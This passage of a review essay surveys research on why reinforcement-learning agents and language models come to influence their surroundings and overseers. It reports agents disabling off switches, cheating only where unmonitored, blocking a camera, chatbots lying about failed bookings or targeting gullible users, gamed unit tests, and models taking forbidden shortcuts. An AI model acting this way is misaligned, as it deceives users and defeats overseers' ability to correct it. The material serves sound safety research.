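| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 (simplified) | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four opponent failed to play in the rightmost column 20% of the time, so a reckless attack there sometimes won. The paper gives inconsistent scores for conditioning on total reward in this task. In the text, the score is at most 0.2, which would put the method below conservative Q-learning instead of above it. ESPER scores higher than both methods in either case.

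Two further results support the explanation. In 2048, increasing the training data from 5% to all five million steps did not improve the policy conditioned on total reward, but it brought ESPER's scores closer to those requested. Among ESPER agents trained with different settings on the gambling task, those whose cluster labels still contained information about luck did worse. However, the method depends on learning a decent model of the dynamics, and its adversarial training can be sensitive to settings such as the learning rate.

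Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, start from a starker case. One action leads to a reward of 100 with probability 0.01, and another always gives 10. A policy told to achieve 100 picks the long shot, which averages 1. They let the policy condition on a learned summary z of the future, and require z to carry no information about chance:

I(s'; z | history, s, a) = 0,

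with the same requirement for the reward. Mutual information is an average KL divergence, in this case between the next-state probabilities with and without knowledge of z. The requirement therefore sets the state divergence to zero for every summary the policy could be given. A summary that revealed "this episode earned 100" would raise the long shot's chance from 1% to certainty, a divergence of 4.6 nats.

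Earlier methods had penalised how much z reveals about the future. Yang and colleagues point out that such a penalty doesn't separate information about actions from information about luck, so a penalty strong enough to keep luck out of z also stops the policy from learning varied behaviour. They also object to conditioning on average reward, as ESPER does, because two very different strategies may have the same average and the policy would then blend them. Their method samples many values of z, estimates the reward that follows from each and uses the one with the highest estimate. It performed significantly better than Decision Transformer where rewards and transitions were highly random.

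The problem went unnoticed for a while because the standard benchmarks, such as Atari games and simulated walking robots, are nearly deterministic, so the two backups give nearly the same results on them.

### An agent that misjudges its own later choices

Modeling chance correctly isn't enough for good planning. *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025) gives the example of a mountain race in which nothing about the route is random. A runner can take a ridge or a forest trail, and each forks halfway. On the ridge, one branch leads to certain success and the other into a chasm. Both forest branches are slower, so each leads to success with probability ¾.

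Suppose the runner chooses at random by default and then conditions on success. A random runner succeeds half the time on the ridge and ¾ of the time in the forest, so the conditioned policy takes the ridge only 40% of the time. But a runner who conditions on success again at the fork will never choose the chasm. The ridge is therefore the better choice, but the policy favors the forest because it is calculated as if later choices will be random. Karwowski and Douglas call this *incoherence*. Fixing the dynamics makes no difference, because each choice of path has only one possible result.

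Their remedy is to retrain the policy on its own behaviour and condition again. For the race, the numbers work out as follows.

| Rounds of conditioning | Chance of taking the ridge | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 1 | 40% | 85% |
| 2 | 47% | 87% |
| 3 | 54% | 89% |
| 10 | 90% | 97% |

They prove that with deterministic dynamics, retraining by conditioning a second time gives the same policy as conditioning once with the rewards doubled. They also suggest a link to the finding that deep reinforcement learning tends to succeed on tasks where the best action for a random player is also the best for an expert, a condition the mountain race doesn't meet.

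The paper's claim that each round of retraining raises the expected total reward is not generally true when the dynamics are random. The earlier gamble is a counterexample. Starting from an even choice between the gamble and a safe −3, one round of conditioning gives the gamble a probability of 67%, the second 80% and the third 89%, while the average reward falls from −6 to −8.3. Each round does raise the probability of "success", as defined by the optimality variable. That is what the designer wants if success is a real event, like finishing a race. Otherwise, retraining entrenches the optimism, and the designer still needs the fixed-dynamics backup. The paper's experiments cover only toy problems, so it remains unclear how much incoherence harms large models.

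### When training rewards a change in the data

These tests gave the agent no reason to alter its surroundings beyond finishing its task, so they support the constraint only as a way to correct bad predictions. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* directly tests whether a learner that should optimize only its present performance will still change its future data to make later rounds easier.

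One of their tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always gains ½ now and loses 1 in the next round. An agent that counts only the current reward should defect every time, and it passes the test if it does. If it cooperates, it has accepted a loss now to reach a better state. The current move fully determines the next state, so the agent cannot assume lucky transitions, and the state divergence is zero whatever it does.

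The other test is a prediction task with two targets that both average zero, and the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one target, this removes the randomness from the other in the next round. The learner can therefore make a slightly worse prediction in one round to make the next round easier to predict.

Learners trained in the ordinary way almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel. It regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still ignored the future, and the rewards were unchanged. But with large populations and frequent copying, the learners often failed by cooperating with their future selves or making the distorted prediction.

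Population-based training leads to cooperation partly because its copying step has a longer time horizon than the learners do. When the researchers replaced it with an outer learning loop that added up rewards, cooperation appeared only if the loop covered more than one round. But population-based training produced cooperation even when it copied after every round and used only the latest reward. This is likely because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so it tends to be in the better state and to have a higher score when the copying happens.

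Correlation alone can be enough for an agent to learn to cooperate. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of how much each action earns, and with a discount factor of zero it ignores later rewards completely. It still learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. Since the agent usually repeated its last move, most of its experience of cooperating came just after it had cooperated, which made cooperation look better than it was. The agent always defected unless the researchers gave it a favourable start, with a cooperative first state and one invented memory of a bad defection.

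As described earlier, an agent has no use for influence if its objective covers a single step. Every learner in these experiments had such an objective, but the training process restored the motive for influence, or at least the behaviour it would produce. A designer would have seen no sign of this in the reward function.

Their remedy, *context swapping*, rotates the learners through copies of the environment, so that whatever one learner does to improve the next round benefits a different learner. With swapping, Q-learning passed every time. Swapping also brought results on both tests nearly back to the level of ordinary training, except in a small population of ten with copying after every round, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

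### A simulated news site

The same researchers built a toy news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A recommender tries to predict what each visitor will click and puts one article at the top. Seeing an article always increases that user type's interest in its topic, and users who like the top article become more likely to return. The users respond to whatever system is running, as in performative reinforcement learning.

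Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner. It also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster, and changed the interests more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience had usually narrowed to a single type of user.

Faster learning could explain part of this, since any recommender shifts its users in this simulation, and a good one may shift them more. The researchers therefore compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Below about 60% accuracy, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training, and above that it caused more. This fits the idea that only fairly strong learners discover the advantage of having predictable users, although the experiment doesn't isolate the incentive as well as the prisoner's dilemma does. The pattern appeared only when the mix of users changed faster than their interests.

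Context swapping didn't work on the news site. The copies of the site became less alike as their audiences changed, so a learner that moved between them kept meeting users who needed different predictions. With ordinary training, swapping mainly slowed learning, and with population-based training it had no significant effect on how far the users shifted. This is a serious limitation, because a real company's markets would presumably differ from the start.

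### When a person overrides the agent

People sometimes replace an agent's action with another, for example by taking the wheel of a self-driving car. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, asked whether agents learn to prevent this. They added to the Markov decision process a probability P(a|π,s) that action a is carried out when the agent has policy π in state s. Without interference, this equals π(a|s).

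The experiments compared four learning algorithms that differ in how they treat the agent's next action. Q-learning values the next state as if the agent will carry out the best action there. Virtual Sarsa values it as if the agent will carry out the action its policy picks. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that was actually carried out, even if it was an override. Evolution strategies ignore individual actions and keep the policies that earn the most total reward.

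Two of the tests take place in small grids. In one, a supervisor may interrupt the agent at a certain square, leaving it stuck there for the rest of the episode, unless the agent first presses a button that disables the off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward on the way to its goal, but random moves then replace 90% of its actions. In a third test, the agent chooses between a real task and a simulated one, and can either complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in its reward. Honest work earns 2 in the real task and 0 in the simulated one, while exploiting the flaw earns 3 and 1. If the agent chooses the real task, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the run and the agent receives a reward of −3.

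| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky | Behaviour under the supervisor's check | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Enters the real task, cheats everywhere, gets caught | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | The same | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Stays in the simulation and cheats there | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No | Behaves honestly in simulation and cheats in reality | 2.7 |

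The averages follow from the rewards and a 10% chance that the agent ends up in the task it didn't choose. An agent that entered the real task and was always honest would earn 1.8. In the supervisor test, all 100 training runs of each algorithm ended with the same policy. The grid results were a little less consistent. Virtual Sarsa sometimes switched between strategies on the off-switch grid, probably because of its fixed learning rate.

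Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa end up with the policy that would be best if nobody ever interfered, provided the agents keep trying every action in every state. These agents therefore have no incentive to hide from the supervisor or disable the switch. They also have no incentive to protect themselves from damage, so they drink the whisky. The researchers argue that these agents may still be the better choice under supervision, since an agent that cheats openly lets the supervisor see that the reward is wrong.

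The four algorithms differ in whether they count an override as part of the dynamics. They don't differ in optimism about chance, because all four learn from what really happens after each action. In the earlier shutdown example, the chance of being switched off was part of the transition rule, and the agent removed the switch 92% of the time. If the engineers instead record each shutdown as a replaced action, and the agent learns as Q-learning does, it values leaving the switch alone at 10, as if the agent will never be shut down. Removing the switch is still worth 9, so the agent does that only 27% of the time, although the fixed-dynamics constraint holds in both cases.

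The designer can sometimes choose between these descriptions. If the engineers log the action the agent intended instead of the one carried out, the whisky's effect becomes an ordinary transition, and Q-learning learns to avoid it. This works only when the override depends on what the policy does in the current state. The supervisor in the third test checks how the policy would behave in a different state, so no relabelling can turn that check into a transition. *Discovering Agents* (2022) later redrew the causal diagram for this setting to show that the agent sees the state before it decides, but not whether anyone will modify its action.

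The proofs cover agents that store a separate value for every state and action. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, may behave differently. In another test, the override favoured whichever actions the agent was least likely to choose. Evolution strategies learned to choose mostly the worst action and earned an average reward of 0.55. Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa kept choosing the best action and earned −0.46. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, split its choices almost evenly between the best and middle actions and earned −0.54. Langlois and Everitt left the explanation to future work.

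## Language model experiments and deployed systems

Reinforcement learning changes a language model's policy by updating its weights, but it doesn't change how a user reacts to flattery or what a booking tool returns when a server is down. The usual training algorithms learn from the responses that users and tools actually give, so a model can't increase its reward by predicting more favorable ones. Chatbots and software agents therefore satisfy the fixed-dynamics constraint more or less by default. If premise 3 of the safety reading were true, they wouldn't learn to influence the people and systems around them.

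When a model influences someone, it may have sought influence, or training may have reinforced a behaviour that earned reward and happened to affect people. The evidence sometimes fits both explanations. In the small simulated environments, researchers could often read an agent's values from a table. Nobody can do that reliably for a language model, so the conclusions depend heavily on what each experiment compares.

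### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots to please simulated users. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that had already been safety-trained. In each round, the chatbot talked with another language model, which played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. Before the next round, the researchers trained the chatbot on the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples.

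| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Booking help | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky action | Replies that followed a good experience with the action | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
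| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the chatbot's behaviour was almost entirely acceptable, except in some of the advice conversations. The harmful behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as it continued. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, developed them too.

Training on the best-rated conversations can teach a model to repeat choices that succeeded only by luck, as happened with Decision Transformer. This can't happen in the therapy and political settings, because each conversation lasts one turn and the reward is an average over the ratings that the simulated user might give. So optimistic inference can't explain what the chatbot learned there.

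The settings differ in how much the chatbot influences users. In therapy talk, the users already want to continue the habit, and the chatbot only has to approve. In the advice setting, they are undecided, and the chatbot's words change their behaviour, which raises its later ratings. Everitt and colleagues' criterion is used to identify this kind of path from a decision through a person's behaviour to the reward. Williams and colleagues concede that the advice setting is unrealistic, because the harmful action reliably leads to a good experience.

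In a further test, only some of the therapy users were susceptible. These users rewarded encouragement of their harmful habits, while the others rewarded sound advice. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' habits and gave the rest sound advice. The users' profiles made this easier by describing the susceptible ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. In another version, with equal numbers of each kind, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour. The chatbot learned to treat people who liked red differently from people who liked blue, and it learned this faster than it had learned to target gullible users.

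The colour result is evidence that the chatbot picked out these users because training had reinforced a link between the colour and the reward. Liking red doesn't make anyone easier to influence, so the chatbot can't have picked them out by understanding human weakness.

Williams and colleagues also asked a trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before replying, which it hadn't done during training. It almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, and it often seemed willing to manipulate people for their supposed benefit. Earlier research suggests that written reasoning may not reliably reflect how a model reaches its answer, so this may not be evidence of intent, and the researchers draw no firm conclusion. Their before-and-after comparison shows that training on this feedback produced the behaviour, but not whether the chatbot had come to value influence over its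 users.

Adding standard safety examples did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no change after training, and they showed no difference from the original model when only 2% of users were susceptible.

The experiment provides little evidence about long-term manipulation. The researchers tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and produced no more harm than with one or two. All the users were simulated, so the results don't estimate how often real people would respond this way. They do suggest that a developer couldn't rely on such people being rare.

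### Rewarding one step at a time

If a model influences its surroundings because later rewards reinforce its earlier actions, cutting that connection should stop the behaviour. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested this. (Farquhar also worked on path-specific objectives.) MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent chooses the action a that maximises

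r_I(s,a) + r_A(s,a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. In the notation of the fixed-dynamics backup, r_A takes the place of E[V(s')]. The agent can still make plans that pay off later, but only if the overseer can see the point of each step beforehand.

The path criterion implies that a MONA agent has an instrumental control incentive on the immediate result of its action and on the two rewards for that action, but not on any later state or reward. An agent trained in the ordinary way also has an incentive to control the later states and rewards.

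The simplest of their three tests is a grid of 16 squares with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want it to push in one box, and a camera ends the episode when it detects this. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in both. This takes extra steps, but the reward for the second box is far larger than the penalty for those steps.

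Their agent plans with the exact transition table, using the fixed-dynamics backup without the entropy bonus. When it looks one step ahead, with accurate approval, it pushes in one box as intended. When it looks further ahead, it blocks the camera. The table is the same in both cases and the state divergence is always zero, so the difference comes from how much later reward the agent counts. The reason for blocking the camera is also known in this test. The states that follow have higher values because the agent can continue from them, so this is influence-seeking as defined earlier.

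Farquhar and colleagues repeated the test with neural networks. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from their released data. After ordinary training, the agent exploited the camera 91.5% of the time and did what the designers wanted 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. An agent that had never discovered the exploit would also score well on this test, so Farquhar and colleagues started another run from a policy that always used it. MONA training removed the behaviour in about as many steps as it takes to learn the task from scratch.

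The other two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google. In one, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Its reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model was repeating one trivial test ten times. For a problem that asked for a sorted list, it tested only a list that was already in order and submitted code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model received the same rewards, but the reward for its code didn't affect how it learned to write tests. Its code sorted the list. Over the whole experiment, it earned less measured reward than the ordinary model but did much better on separate, high-quality tests.

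In the final test, the model summarised a loan application and then decided on it using only the summary. The designers didn't want it to consider nationality, but they built the data so that considering it would raise the model's score. The best possible average reward without using nationality was 0.4. The MONA model roughly reached that level and the ordinary model exceeded it. Changing the nationality on otherwise identical applications greatly reduced the ordinary model's score but didn't affect the MONA model's, which shows that nationality had affected the ordinary model's decisions.

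A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. In one experiment the researchers reversed the sign of the monitor's reward by mistake, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality, but it still didn't. They think it probably avoided the subject even before training. This result makes it less likely that the ordinary model had learned to hide what it was doing. The information got into the summary because it improved the later decision, and the model didn't need a motive to deceive the monitor to do this.

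In both language model tests, the two versions received the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards reinforced earlier actions, so the comparison shows which part of the training caused the behaviour. Unlike the grid test, it doesn't show why the model chose an action.

### What MONA gives up

An agent trained this way can't learn a plan whose value the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that looked like a blunder to top players and later proved brilliant. They prove that MONA loses no performance if the approval reflects the true value of the best policy. If the approval reflects how well an expert would do if they took over after the current action, the agent does at least as well as that expert. In practice they expect some loss, and they don't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, whose failures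 people could still detect and correct.

MONA also does not prevent one-step exploits. In the programming test, for example, the model could have written code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. An agent can also still gain by persuading its overseer that an action is good. MONA would have made no difference in Williams and colleagues' therapy setting, because the conversation ended after one reply.

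The method depends on basing approval on foresight. When the researchers instead based it on what happened after a separate, frozen model finished the loan task, nationality affected the decisions again, because the model being trained had learned to write summaries that influenced the frozen one. In a causal diagram, the approval would now be downstream of the action's real effects, which explains why this happened.

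Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the grid test with one that had learned from examples. The best version never exploited the camera, but this may be because it did very little at all: it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so these results may be due more to the short training than to the learned overseer.

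### Instrumental goals over the course of training

In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), He, Li and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals, such as avoiding shutdown. Their benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks in six categories, and another language model judges whether each answer shows the behaviour being tested.

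*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) ran this benchmark on 16 successive versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think. The model's developers trained it first to imitate example answers, then with direct preference optimisation, and finally with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

| Stage of training | Answers judged instrumental |
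|---|---|
| After imitating examples | 25.0% |
| After preference optimisation | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

Alparslan and colleagues describe an early rise followed by a decline, and the decline is better supported. Most of the rise happened before reinforcement learning began. The peak at step 200 is higher than the 34.2% at step 175 and the 38.2% at step 275, but with only 76 tasks, that could easily be noise. In a larger model from the same family, the behaviour also fell after reinforcement learning, from 35.5% to 22.4%, but they tested only two versions of that model.

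They suggest that rewarding correct mathematics and code gives a model little reason to acquire resources or protect itself. This fits the path criterion, because nothing outside the problem affects the model's score. They also suggest that staying close to a reference policy may limit such behaviour. That explanation seems less likely here, because the rate rose during preference optimisation, which uses a reference policy, and fell during reinforcement learning, which Olmo 3's developers ran without the KL penalty.

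The scores may also be unreliable, because GPT-4o judged the answers and a second judge agreed with it on only 69% of them on average and 55% at the peak. The evaluation cut off each answer at 1,024 tokens, which a reasoning model can use up before it reaches a conclusion. If later versions reasoned for longer, unfinished answers could explain some of the decline.

The benchmark measures what a model writes about a hypothetical situation, and some of its prompts invite the behaviour. One prompt, about planning a conference, includes a request for any steps that humans might not immediately notice. Comparing successive versions shows when the answers changed, but not whether the model lost an inclination to seek influence or just became less likely to write about one. Alparslan and colleagues leave that question open.

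### Does it matter whether the shortcut works?

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) come closer to testing a model's reasons, because they vary whether an action is useful. They gave ten models seven office-like tasks on a simulated computer, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. For example, a model that had to keep a cloud service within its budget could request an extension or move credits from another team without approval. In another task, a model could save a program's work through the proper tools or disable the controls that were about to shut the program down.

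They ran every task under eight conditions. The table gives the number of runs, out of 210 in each condition, in which a model took the shortcut.

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
| The same, with critical stakes | 4 |
| Critical stakes and existential framing | 3 |
| Vague rule about the shortcut | 14 |
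| Permitted and useful | 17 |
| Permitted but useless | 1 |
| Forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |

Models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). The shortcut was permitted in 18 of those 86 runs, so the rate of rule-breaking was lower.

The two permitted conditions provide the most direct evidence about why models took the shortcut. They took it 17 times when it helped with the task and once when it didn't. In a causal diagram, making the shortcut useless removes the arrow from the shortcut to the task's success. The drop from 17 to one is hard to explain as a habit that models follow regardless of the consequences, so they took the shortcut as a means to completing the task.

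The models, though, seem to have been trying to complete their assigned task. A review of the 86 runs confirmed that in 83 the model took a shortcut to try to complete the task, and in 74 of those it had tried the official procedure first. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users. A model that moves another team's credits to finish a job does gain control over those credits, but the experiment gives no sign that it took control for use beyond that job.

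All ten models faced the same tools and rules, yet their rates ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 to 17.3% for Gemini 3 Flash. Fixed dynamics evidently allow very different policies. Small changes to the instructions also affected behavior. In a follow-up where a procedure was blocked, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Either a reminder of the policy or an approved way to report the obstacle reduced this to 4 of 18.

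The experiment can distinguish useful shortcuts from useless ones, but it can't separate the effects of different kinds of training. It compares finished models from several companies, so reinforcement learning, imitation of human text and safety training could all have contributed to the differences between the models.

### Recommender systems

A recommender system chooses what people see and learns from their reactions, so it can change their preferences and may have an incentive to. Williams and colleagues cite work by Carroll and colleagues (2022) and by Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) as showing that such an incentive can arise in practice. This evidence comes from simulations in which, as with the simulated news site described earlier, the researchers decide how users' interests respond to what they see. Such simulations can show that a system would exploit changeable preferences, but not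 how changeable real people's preferences are.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) addressed that question in field experiments, replacing the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 US election. This changed what people saw and how much time they spent on the platforms, but had no significant effect on political polarisation. The result is evidence against a large, quick effect on political attitudes. Slower effects are still possible, and people's tastes in music or videos may well be easier to shift than their politics.

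Even a clear change in users' preferences wouldn't show that a system had an incentive to cause it. In the simulation that tested path-specific objectives, random recommendations changed users' interests too. Identifying an incentive would require comparing systems that differ in whether they benefit from the change, and measuring the result in real people. The simulations include only the comparison and the field experiment only the measurement, so the cause of any drift in users' preferences on deployed recommenders remains largely unknown.

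### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025, and it was clearly more sycophantic than the one before. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

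OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. The model's memory of earlier conversations may also have increased sycophancy in some cases. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post that reproduces OpenAI's first statement, adds that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

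Users' approval affected the release as well as the training. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. OpenAI was choosing between models partly by how much users liked them, which can favour agreeable models even if their training doesn't. Population-based training had a similar effect in the small simulated environments.

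*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots in public use, describes a related problem. The developers trained models to predict when users would give a thumbs-up. The predictions agreed well with the main reward model in a small study, but proved unsuitable as a direct reward. People tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common, so the predictor favoured flattery. They also tend to rate the final answer rather than earlier clarifying questions, so it favoured long answers over questions. The developers now use these predictions only to help rank candidate replies.

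This bias comes from when people click, and a chatbot trained on those clicks would become more flattering without having influenced anyone's opinion. Reinforcement is therefore the most natural explanation for GPT-4o's behaviour too, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model was seeking influence. But the company made several changes at once, and its post reports no experiment that removes them one at a time, so we don't know how much the thumbs-up data contributed.
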